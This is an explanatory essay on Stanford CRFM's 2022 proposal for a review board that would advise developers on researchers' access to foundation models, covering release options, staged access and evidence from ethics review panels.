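# Stanford's 2022 proposal for a foundation models review board

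## What Stanford proposed in May 2022, and why

The foundation models review board was a proposed panel that would advise AI developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models, and on what terms. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) put the idea forward on 17 May 2022 in a blog post called *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A developer such as OpenAI would announce that a model was open for study, and researchers would submit two- or three-page proposals for the work they had in mind. The board would review these proposals rather than approve models, and it would recommend an answer to each one, but the developer would make the decision.

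### The centre and the models it studies

CRFM was then about nine months old. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced it in *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) as an initiative within the institute, involving more than 175 researchers from ten or more departments. Liang, a computer scientist and the centre's director, described its beginnings in an interview that Potts (2022) published as *Podcast episode: Percy Liang*. He had started by asking a colleague, half on a whim, why Stanford shouldn't train its own GPT-3. As more people joined the conversation, he realised that a university could do more than copy an industry model, because it could also bring economists, lawyers, medical researchers and philosophers to the subject. Reich is one of the philosophers. Bommasani and Liang had led the writing of the centre's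 first report, and Creel and Reich were among its hundred or so other contributors.

That report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Most of the training is self-supervised, which means that the model learns from exercises made from the data itself, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence, and nobody has to label examples by hand. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard example. It learned to continue text, and it turned out that it could also answer questions, summarise and translate when a user described the task.

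Nobody programs these abilities into the model individually, so even the developer may not know what the model can do or where it fails. Many applications also rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one model passes to everything built on it. Both problems are reasons to have more people examine the models.

How closely outsiders can examine a model depends on what the developer releases. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training (GPT-3 has 175 billion of them). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, study how it works internally and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. The usual alternative is to offer access through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Users send text and receive text back, and the developer can monitor their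 use and cut off access.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that academia was falling behind in foundation model research. Machine learning researchers had grown used to publishing their code and data, but this was becoming less common with foundation models. Smaller models that universities could afford were only a partial substitute, because some abilities had appeared only in models above a certain size. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote in the 2021 report that the field had no agreement on when a model is "safe" to release, and that now was the time to establish professional norms. The May 2022 proposal suggested how the field might establish them.

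The proposal's scope is narrow. Liang and colleagues use "release" to mean research access, in which a developer gives outside researchers a model, its code or its data. They exclude products and trials in which a developer puts a model in front of users to collect feedback, as Google was doing with its AI Test Kitchen. Bommasani and colleagues had written a year earlier that foundation models affect society directly through deployment, so the board would have no part in the decisions with the most immediate effect on the public. The line between research access and products is also blurry in practice, since researchers studied GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which was a commercial product.

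### Who gave access to what

In the spring of 2022 the main developers followed quite different policies. Liang and colleagues placed EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience at the open end.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and by early 2022 its volunteers had published a model with 20 billion parameters. In an earlier post on why it would release a large language model, the group argued that important safety research needs the model itself and not just its outputs, especially research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It also held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed every well-funded rival that the method worked. Nobody measured that figure; it expresses the group's confidence. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model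 with, for example, a quadrillion parameters, since no one could know what such a system might be capable of.

Meta had released language models before, and in May 2022 it released more. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented models ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, though Meta gave the largest one only to researchers who asked for it. BigScience, a project led by the AI company Hugging Face, was still working on the large multilingual models it planned to publish.

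OpenAI preferred to widen access in steps. In early 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of malicious use, then released it later that year (InfoQ, 2021). With GPT-3 it kept the weights and offered an API. When it launched the API in 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for this choice: revenue would help fund its research, the models were too big for most people to run, and it could restrict API access if someone misused it, which it could not do after publishing a model. A programme for academics took a very limited number of researchers at first and had tens of thousands of applicants. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list (OpenAI, 2021), so by the time of the Stanford proposal any developer in a supported country could sign up.

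Microsoft was more selective, giving some academics a private preview of its Turing language models through its Turing Academic Program, which has since ended. The programme's page lists nine collaborating institutions, including Stanford.

Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher, but not the models themselves. PaLM was a few weeks old, and Slator, a trade publication, had reported complaints from scientists, including Gary Marcus, who objected that the scientific community had no access. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, does list controlled or staged release among the ways to deal with harms after training, so DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have differed more in practice than in principle.

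GPT-3 and the largest OPT model were the same size and performed about equally well on many tests, but approved researchers could obtain the OPT model's weights, while they could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers. Researchers' access to a model depended at least as much on who had built it as on how dangerous it was.

### Why not let each developer decide?

Liang and colleagues objected to each developer deciding its policy by itself. In the interview with Potts a month later, Liang called this a lack of legitimacy and compared it to climate change, where one party's decision affects everyone who shares the space. He and his colleagues did not expect these organisations to converge on one policy, and they did not say which of the policies was right.

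The climate comparison fits the first of Liang and colleagues' two reasons. If a single developer releases a powerful but unsafe model, it can harm people who had no say in the decision, even if every other developer is careful. Liang and colleagues did not claim that the models of 2022 were that dangerous, and they accepted that someone might reasonably judge the current risks too small to justify limits on fairly open release. They worried about the pace of development, because nobody could say what the next models would be able to do, and a policy that was acceptable for GPT-3 might be bad for its successors.

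EleutherAI's argument about the GPT-3 paper is a serious difficulty for Stanford's proposal. If others can rebuild a model soon after it is announced (EleutherAI cites an OpenAI estimate of about six months at best), then a developer that withholds its model only delays access briefly. But I think this counts mostly against restraint by one developer acting alone, which Liang and colleagues were also arguing against. A joint norm would still have to reach the people who would rebuild the model, including volunteers.

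Their other reason is that developers who do not share what they learn will waste effort discovering the same harms separately, and part of the burden of each rediscovery will fall on the public. Liang and colleagues add that collaboration and transparency can help with a "collective action problem", a term they take from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

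In a collective action problem, everybody would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues apply this to AI companies. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and the study of social effects, and it defects if it cuts that spending to move faster. If one company cuts, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut too. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their systems are riskier.

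The paper puts this as a game between two companies. The first company receives $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates and the other defects, $c$ if it defects while the other cooperates, and $d$ if both defect. Let $p$ be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other will cooperate. Then it does better to cooperate when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a=3$, $b=0$, $c=4$ and $d=1$. Cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $3p+1$, so the company defects no matter how much it trusts its rival. The rival reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. If fines or angry customers lower $c$ from 4 to 2, defecting is worth $p+1$, and cooperating is better whenever $p$ is above one half.

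Trust matters in the second version, and so does anything that builds it, such as seeing what the other company is doing. In the first version, trust achieves nothing until the payoffs change. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, lists four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, increased transparency, and incentives for meeting standards. Liang and colleagues rely on technical collaboration and transparency. Transparency mostly builds trust. Shared lessons might change the payoffs somewhat by making careful work easier, but neither strategy penalizes a company as a fine would.

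The 2019 argument seems to me to carry over only in part to a review board for research access. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they say that this may be false and that they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios. More importantly, they describe a race to develop and sell systems, whereas the Stanford proposal sets products aside. A developer that turns researchers away saves itself some trouble and keeps some secrets, but it is not obvious that this wins the race. The collective action problem is a good reason for AI companies to have common norms of some kind, but a weaker reason for this particular board.

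### Scrutiny and misuse

Liang and colleagues argue for giving outsiders access because people can adapt a foundation model to so many purposes that no single organisation will foresee all the risks or benefits. They want researchers from many institutions, cultures, languages and disciplines to examine the models, and broader release makes that easier.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives a small example of how restricted access affects research. They tested the largest OPT model and GPT-3 on recognising hate speech, running GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. OPT did considerably better, scoring 0.667 against 0.628 on F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with no worked examples in the prompt, and 0.759 against 0.354 in one test with several examples. The researchers could only speculate about the cause. OPT may have benefited from the unmoderated social media discussions in its training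 data, or the API may have included safety controls that were not part of the original GPT-3. With GPT-3's weights, they could have run the original model and checked the second explanation.

But the same weights would be just as useful to someone with worse intentions. Liang and colleagues warn that a broad release, even one aimed at researchers, could let somebody use a model without the necessary safeguards and cause harm. A well-meaning group can also do damage by building a service on a research model, and terms of use that forbid this don't physically stop anyone.

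A developer that releases nothing has more control over immediate dangers, while one that releases everything lets the world learn more about long-term ones. Liang and colleagues do not believe anyone can fully resolve this tradeoff, but they think a single scale from closed to open makes the choice look starker than it is, because a developer can also vary which parts of a model it shares, with whom, when and under what supervision.

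## The four release questions: what, to whom, when and how

Sastry had already argued against treating release as a yes-or-no choice. The argument appeared in a commentary on the centre's 2021 report, published by Stanford CRFM as *In response to “On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models”* (2021). Even two APIs can return different things. OpenAI's returned text, while the API of Cohere, another developer, could return embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text and have more uses than generated prose. Sastry thought there might be many more unexplored options. Liang and colleagues organised release options under four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how.

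### What: direct assets

Direct assets let someone use an existing model. Liang and colleagues list three, each giving the researcher more freedom and the developer less control than the one before.

The most restrictive form of access is an evaluation that the developer runs. A researcher sends in a test, and the developer's staff run it on the model and send back the results. In an example from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the structure of COVID-19 before it had built any way for them to use the model. This arrangement suits a researcher who knows all the questions in advance, but not one who needs to see one answer before choosing the next question. Every request also has to wait for the developer's staff.

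With API access, researchers can send their own queries and follow up on anything odd, though the developer can limit the number of queries. With the weights, they can do deeper work, such as inventing new methods of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task).

Liang and colleagues describe API access as a form of structured access, Shevlane's term for a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around those limits by altering the system or building their own version. Without them, a user could retrain the model to do what the developer had forbidden.

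Publishing some of a model's files and holding back others does not give the same protection. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Shevlane concludes that if users have enough information for a model's good uses, they also have enough for the bad ones.

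An exception to the ranking is for a developer to keep the weights on machines it controls and let researchers work on them there. Sastry had suggested handling the inside of a model like a healthcare dataset, with researchers submitting analysis jobs remotely. Shevlane describes a similar arrangement in which a researcher uploads an interpretability tool and the developer runs it. This would give researchers much of what they want from weights while the developer kept the control it has over an API. But the more a developer reveals about the inside of a model, the easier the model becomes to rebuild. Shevlane leaves open whether outsiders could safely study single neurons or only the model's behaviour at a higher level.

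The ranking also holds only if researchers can afford to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a component available and making it accessible. Access depends on resources, technical usability and whether the model is useful to the person (whether it works in their language, for instance). Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it, even at reduced numerical precision, required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly \$25,000 each, or \$200,000 before servers. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself but sold access at \$10 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of input. A small university lab could therefore do more with GPT-4 than with Llama.

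### What: indirect assets

Indirect assets, such as papers, training code, training data and computing power, help people understand how a developer made a model or build another one. Researchers can use them to try a new model design, or to retrain a model without part of the data and see what changes. Weights alone are not enough for this research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can tell whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data without comparing the model with that data.

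Liang and colleagues count publishing a paper as a form of release. If a paper describes the model, data and training in enough detail, a well-funded group can build its own version, and the original developer has no say over how it is used. By this standard, Google's PaLM paper was a release. They say that in practice a paper is not enough to reproduce a model in full, and they cite the logbook Meta kept while training OPT.

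*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that open code for training GPT-3 would have brought forward EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model by two months and Meta's largest OPT model by two weeks. Meta would have gained less because it had more engineers with more experience. A lack of large datasets, and of code to process them, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. These are one analyst's estimates and the ranges are wide (one to six months for EleutherAI's two), but it makes sense that published code helps most where expertise is scarce. That includes university labs, but also less capable people with bad intentions. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that one of the students who replicated GPT-2 thought a high school student could do it with enough money and Nvidia's published training code.

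Publicity may matter more than any of these assets. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source training tools. Liang and colleagues don't list it as an asset, but developers create publicity as soon as they announce what a model can do.

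They also put understanding a model and building one into a single category, although a developer might want to encourage the first and discourage the second. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) separates the two. Evaluation results, training data and documentation help people analyse risks, while technical papers, training code and configuration settings help them replicate the model. The groups overlap, since an exact replica also needs the original training data. Still, a developer that is more interested in getting criticism than in having its model replicated can use the division to decide what to publish first.

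### To whom

Liang and colleagues divide the people outside the developer into three rings. The inner ring is colleagues the developer knows and trusts, the middle ring is people who answer a public call and win the developer's approval, and the outer ring is the general public. Trust decreases and diversity increases from the inner ring to the outer. The review board would work in the middle ring, where someone has to decide which applicants should get access.

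Sharing a model with trusted researchers may still require a contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four research partners before releasing the largest version. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily people fell for disinformation generated by the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Under OpenAI's standard terms, partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

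Each agreement took a lot of negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that it might be better to vet researchers once and then let them use several models on the same terms, which would suit the middle ring well. They also warned that every extra partner made a leak or hack more likely.

Limits on access are harder to enforce when a developer shares weights than when it runs an API, because approved recipients may pass the weights on to the general public. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that gated downloads are unreliable because researchers share things with others in their circle, though she still saw some value in the obstacle they create. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that it is hard to control who has the weights.

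### When

Liang and colleagues want developers to release models in stages, with each stage adding a stronger asset or a wider audience. The timing should depend on the model, including its results in safety evaluations, and on outside conditions, such as how much time has passed and what other models exist.

The precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime it monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found some people discussing misuse but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that such monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. During those nine months, two researchers outside OpenAI published a similar model, partly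 to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the largest version would not stop motivated people, who could build their own now that OpenAI had described the method.

OpenAI varied the size of the model from one stage to the next, whereas Liang and colleagues would vary the asset or the audience and set conditions for moving between stages. For example, before the general public gets access, enough time should have passed for analysis and the model should have met a safety standard. Each condition covers a weakness in the other, since tests catch only the problems they are designed to find and a delay is no use if nobody examines the model. But Liang and colleagues don't say how long the delay should be, which tests the model should pass or who should judge the results. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before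 publication and had called for principled ways of doing it, but the 2022 proposal leaves most of that work undone.

Developers can sensibly consider what other models exist, because withholding something that people can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one decides when they all release their models. Liang and colleagues wanted common norms because of a version of this problem.

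Solaiman's 2023 framework puts release on a single scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. It makes distinctions that the 2022 scheme lacks. A hosted model, such as an image generator that people use through a website, allows less research than an API, and a downloadable model may come without the training data that a fully open one includes. The scale also makes many systems easy to compare, and Solaiman used it to show that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Staged release fits the scale poorly because it is a timetable and can pass through several of the other levels. GPT-2 is classed as staged because of how OpenAI first released it, though anyone can now download it. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about time separately.

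### How

The fourth question is about what happens after release. Liang and colleagues compare a developer's responsibility for a model to maintaining software, an idea they take from Raffel's *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (2021). Raffel noticed that developers rarely update a model after releasing it, and people keep using it until a better one comes along. If Python had never been updated after its first version, it would lack thousands of bug fixes.

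Raffel wanted a large community to improve shared models, as volunteers do with Python. Liang and colleagues more modestly suggest that researchers should be able to report faults to the developer in public, much as programmers file bug reports. They also say the developer should tell everyone who uses a model when the model is updated or withdrawn.

Notice that a model has been withdrawn is useful, but a researcher still needs that model to repeat an experiment. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2025 that models behind an API can change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes research harder to reproduce.

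Raffel's version numbers would solve part of this problem. A "patch" would change only the parameters and cause no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. A "minor" release might change the design while keeping most of the parameters, and a "major" one could replace the whole model. Researchers would then know roughly how far to trust their old results, provided the developer also kept the old versions running. But testing an update properly can mean trying it on dozens of tasks, and Raffel accepted that this could cost too much for every change.

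### One model in three stages

Suppose a developer has trained a language model called Heron. The waiting times and tests in this example are invented, because the 2022 proposal does not specify any.

| Stage | Asset | Audience | Gate before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluations that the developer runs | Five research groups that the developer trusts | The developer has finished its own safety tests |
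| 2 | API access with a limit on queries | Researchers who answer a public call and win approval | Three months have passed, and Heron has passed a test for leaking personal data |
| 3 | Weights to download | The general public | Six more months have passed, and outside testers find that even a retrained Heron helps fraudsters no more than existing public models do |

In the first stage, one of the five groups finds that Heron outputs real phone numbers from its training data. The developer retrains the model, and the group repeats its test before the API opens.

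In the second stage, a researcher finds that Heron gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili that it refuses to give in English. None of the original five groups had tested it in Swahili. The researcher files a public report. The developer blocks medical questions the same day, and later issues a corrected version and notifies every user.

Heron passes the tests for the third stage, and the developer publishes the weights. A few months later, somebody combines the model with a new voice-cloning program to run convincing telephone scams. The outside testers could not have tried this, because the program didn't exist yet. Shevlane had this kind of case in mind when he warned that a technology's effects can depend on other technologies that arrive later. During the second stage, the developer could have closed the scammer's account. Now it can take Heron off its website and publish a safer version,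 but the scammer will keep using the old one.

### After the weights are out

Bommasani and Liang, who helped write the 2022 proposal, described this difficulty more bluntly in a later paper with Kapoor and colleagues, where they called the open release of weights irreversible. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering a model, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. "Deprecation" can mean switching off the old model when it is offered through an API, but for published weights it is little more than a request to stop using them.

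This makes the gate before the weights are released much more important than the others, because it is the last one the developer controls. Under the 2022 scheme, a release can move to the next stage through either a stronger asset or a wider audience, but the two carry different risks. A developer that increases its API users from one hundred to ten thousand can reverse the decision. If it gives the weights to the first hundred, it may not be able to. Users who can fine-tune a model through an API can sometimes remove its safeguards, as Solaiman and colleagues pointed out in 2025, but the developer can then withdraw the fine-tuning service.

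Even the final stage of a release can be controlled only if the weights stay secret until the developer releases them. Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version before releasing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Even excellent conditions set by a review board for the next stage would have made no difference.

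Whether any of this does serious harm depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search, but found too little research to answer this for most kinds of misuse. When the added risk is small, permanent copies are mostly a benefit, because researchers can repeat an experiment years later without the developer's permission. When it is large, the developer would do better to skip the third stage and let approved researchers work on weights it hosts, an option Liang and colleagues mention only briefly. The developer could then monitor its critics' work and revoke their access, which is a good reason for someone else to help decide who gets access.

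## How a request for access would be reviewed

Liang and colleagues lay out five steps for handling a request for access. The developer posts a call, and a researcher submits a proposal. The board then reviews and discusses the proposal and makes a recommendation. The developer considers the recommendation, makes a decision, and releases whatever it has approved. Most of this process comes from the review of grant applications and conference papers, so the record of those reviews gives some idea of how well the board might have worked.

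### The call and the proposal

In the call, a developer would say which models are available and which research it considers most urgent. Liang and colleagues suggest something like the call for the Turing Academic Program, in which Microsoft invited academics to study how its language models behave, what unintended effects they might have, and how to reduce any harm.

A clear call saves researchers from asking for things the developer will never share. It also lets the developer set the agenda. A company that fears copyright lawsuits could invite work on bias and leave its training data out of the call. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the board could consider a proposal on a subject the call left out.

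To request access, a researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented language model from the release example, has reached the second stage and invites proposals. Ana Duarte, a computer scientist who is also invented, wants to study memorisation, where a model repeats passages of its training data word for word. The table shows what Liang and colleagues want in a proposal and what Duarte might write.

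| Part of the proposal | Duarte's answer |
|---|---|
| Goals | Measure how often Heron repeats its training data, and find out where in the model it stores these passages |
| Importance, and what success would teach | Training data can contain private details. The study would show how many Heron gives away and whether a developer can delete one without retraining the model |
| Preliminary results, if any | A public model with one billion parameters repeated 1% of the passages she tried |
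| Type of access | Heron's weights |
| Compute budget | 2,000 hours on one graphics processor |
| Ethics statement | The tests may bring up private data. She will encrypt it, publish none of it and report it to the developer |
| Linked applications | She has sent a similar proposal to a second developer |

Preliminary results would strengthen a proposal, but they aren't required. That is sensible, because a researcher who needs Heron to see an effect can't demonstrate it on a small model first. Liang and colleagues also ask for linked applications so that reviewers who deal with different developers can coordinate their decisions.

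The ethics statement may be the hardest part to write well. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. They said afterwards that nobody had shown them how to assess such effects. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

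Liang and colleagues cite as a precedent Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that reviews grant proposals. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that the panel's first applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The panel therefore started asking what applicants would do about each risk and how this would change the design of their research. Liang and colleagues ask for both harms and remedies from the beginning, although two or three pages don't leave much room for either.

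### Review, recommendation and release

The board's chairs would assign each proposal to at least three members, including one from the developer. These reviewers would judge the scientific merit of the idea, the importance of the research and the strength of the ethics statement. Liang and colleagues admit that importance is subjective and suggest that research on safety and bias might get priority.

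Reviewers could question the researcher before making up their minds. The two sides might also negotiate over the type of access, and the researcher could revise the request. The chairs would then summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal. The developer could go against this advice, but the wider community would know if it did.

None of the three criteria deals directly with security. Liang and colleagues want researchers to plan for security risks, so a reviewer could mark down the ethics statement if the plan is weak. But a laboratory with an excellent idea and careless computer security would be a good candidate for API access and a bad one for weights. Reviewers could make that distinction more easily with a separate criterion for whether the researcher can protect what the developer releases.

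The chairs would also have a lot of influence, because they write the recommendation, and Liang and colleagues give no rule for counting votes. If two reviewers favour a proposal and the developer's reviewer opposes it, the chairs could recommend approval or decide that approval would be pointless. The process also has no deadline for a decision and no appeal.

Duarte's proposal goes to three reviewers: a member of the developer's staff, a machine learning researcher, and a privacy lawyer. The developer's reviewer likes the study but objects to giving her the weights. The machine learning researcher points out that she doesn't need them for her first goal. Through the API, she can give Heron the first 50 words of a passage and check whether it produces the next 50. The lawyer asks how quickly Duarte would report somebody's medical records if she found them, and Duarte promises to do it within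 a day.

The developer offers API access. Duarte replies that this won't work without some changes. She has to know which passages were in the training data, which even the weights would not have told her. She also worries that the API has a filter that blocks phone numbers, which would make Heron seem to have memorised less than it had. Meta's researchers had the same worry about OpenAI's safety controls when they compared OPT with GPT-3.

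The developer agrees to turn off the filter for her account. It also gives her 20,000 passages from the training data and 20,000 similar ones that were not in it. She needs both sets because a good language model can sometimes complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. If Heron completes 600 of the training passages correctly and only 40 of the others, memorisation explains most of the 600. With a limit of 2,000 queries a day, testing all 40,000 passages takes 20 days.

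Duarte can't achieve her other goal through the API, because she has to examine and change the weights to find out where Heron stores a passage and whether she can delete it. She moves this work into a second proposal. The chairs recommend approving the first proposal and deferring the second until the developer has set up machines on which she can use the weights without taking a copy. The developer follows both recommendations and opens her account.

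If the reviewers had voted on Duarte's original request, they would have had to choose between rejecting a useful study and supporting a release that the developer couldn't undo. The discussion led to a safer way to do half of the work and revealed that she had forgotten to ask for the training passages. Liang and colleagues expected that new information from the reviewers would sometimes change the developer's mind as well.

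### Would review change the research?

The best evidence on how such a review would work comes from the Ethics and Society Review. It began in 2020 because American universities' ethics committees, called institutional review boards, focus on protecting the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, these committees are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Much AI research has no human participants, so nobody reviewed it for harm to society.

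To get researchers' attention, Stanford's HAI, the institute that houses CRFM, does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the Ethics and Society Review. HAI first chooses on merit the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, along with the researchers' statement of the project's risks to society and what they will do about them. The panel includes computer scientists, philosophers, historians and medical researchers.

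Panellists rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It then clears some projects and asks the researchers on the rest to respond, which can lead to several rounds of discussion. The panel then makes a recommendation, but HAI makes the final decision, as the developer would under the Stanford proposal. The feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

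In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back 16 of them (39%), including all six large proposals and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported every project.

One of the small projects aimed to detect workers' stress noninvasively. The researchers recognised that employers or governments could use this for surveillance, but they offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their own data but said little about what might happen once somebody sold the technology. They finally promised to explain the importance of the technology's privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk.

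Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though more than a third of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if they had to. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 37% to 77%.

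The interviews were less encouraging. Of 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made, although another six were at an early stage and expected the review to make a difference. One of the four had rethought the whole project, which began as a study of well-being in buildings and ended up with privacy as its main research question. But one researcher had already collected the data when the panel raised problems with it, which is a good reason to review projects before they start.

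These results show that academics will tolerate such a review and that some find it useful, but not that it prevents harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included the review. The panel raised ethical issues that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. But it eventually supported every proposal, so its first year provides very little evidence of how researchers or funders would react to a refusal.

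By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over \$67 million of AI research, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Misuse was a risk in 61% of the projects it reviewed for the institute, and only bias was more common. Misuse would also be a central concern for a board reviewing requests for model access.

### From decisions to norms

Liang and colleagues wanted to start with specific cases rather than a general policy. They thought benefits and risks would be easier to weigh when the board knows the researcher, the purpose, the model, the type of access and the date. Community norms would then emerge from a series of these decisions, much as judges develop the law case by case.

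Duarte's case could contribute to a norm if the board published its reasons. Other researchers would learn that they can use an API to measure what a model has memorised, provided that the developer turns off its filters and supplies passages from the training data. They would also learn that research on where a model stores a passage requires the weights, and that the board wants such research done on the developer's machines. A researcher with a similar study could then request what it needs from the start, and another developer could offer the same in its call for proposals.

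But suppose that a famous laboratory asks for the weights to run Duarte's first test, and the board recommends giving them. If the board explains that the laboratory has much better security, the norm becomes more precise. If it gives no reason, people will conclude that fame matters most. If it keeps both decisions secret, nobody outside the board learns anything from them.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can turn individual cases into general guidance. Stanford HAI describes a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, with a tool that could also help somebody design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the Stanford panel wanted more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for help. The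 panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also introduced an ethics review in 2020, in which ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for specialists to examine. In 2021 they found several papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The next year, the organisers published a list of withdrawn datasets for authors and reviewers to check (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). In 2023 the conference published a full Code of Ethics, and reviewers flagged 53 papers that year for failing to comply with it (NeurIPS, 2023). The code came partly from guidelines the organisers had been drafting alongside the reviews, so somebody probably has to write norms as well as review cases.

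Norms also require similar decisions in similar cases, and the NeurIPS results are worrying on this point. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) looked at 882 papers that the conference had sent to two separate committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers ($23 \times 22 / 882$), so the reviewers did better than chance, but the committees disagreed on 39 of the 42 papers that either had flagged.

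The Stanford board would avoid this problem because it would review every proposal, not only those that somebody flagged, but it could not avoid disagreement among its reviewers. At NeurIPS 2021, most of the flagged papers each had two ethics reviewers, drawn from a group with diverse expertise. In about a quarter of these cases, one reviewer said that the paper had an ethical issue and the other said that it had none. In about a third, they disagreed on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem. Liang was one of the conference's program chairs that year, so he had seen these difficulties shortly before he and his colleagues proposed the board.

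Disagreement is worst where a community has no settled norms, which is a problem for the whole proposal. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of a 2015 paper on internet censorship, for which researchers used thousands of people's browsers, without asking them, to test which websites were accessible. After long debates, the committee of a networking conference published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The committee clearly took the issue seriously, but it could not settle what was acceptable when researchers in the field disagreed. Liang and colleagues hoped review would produce norms, but review works best when norms already exist. The board's early decisions would probably be inconsistent, and it would have to revisit some of them openly.

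Publishing the board's reasons can be difficult, because a researcher may not want rivals to read an unpublished idea, and a developer may not want to explain a refusal by describing a weakness in its model. Liang and colleagues recommend transparency by default, with confidentiality only in compelling cases, but they leave the board to decide which documents and names to make public. The board could at least publish a short summary of each decision, stating the type of research, the access requested, the access the board recommended and why.

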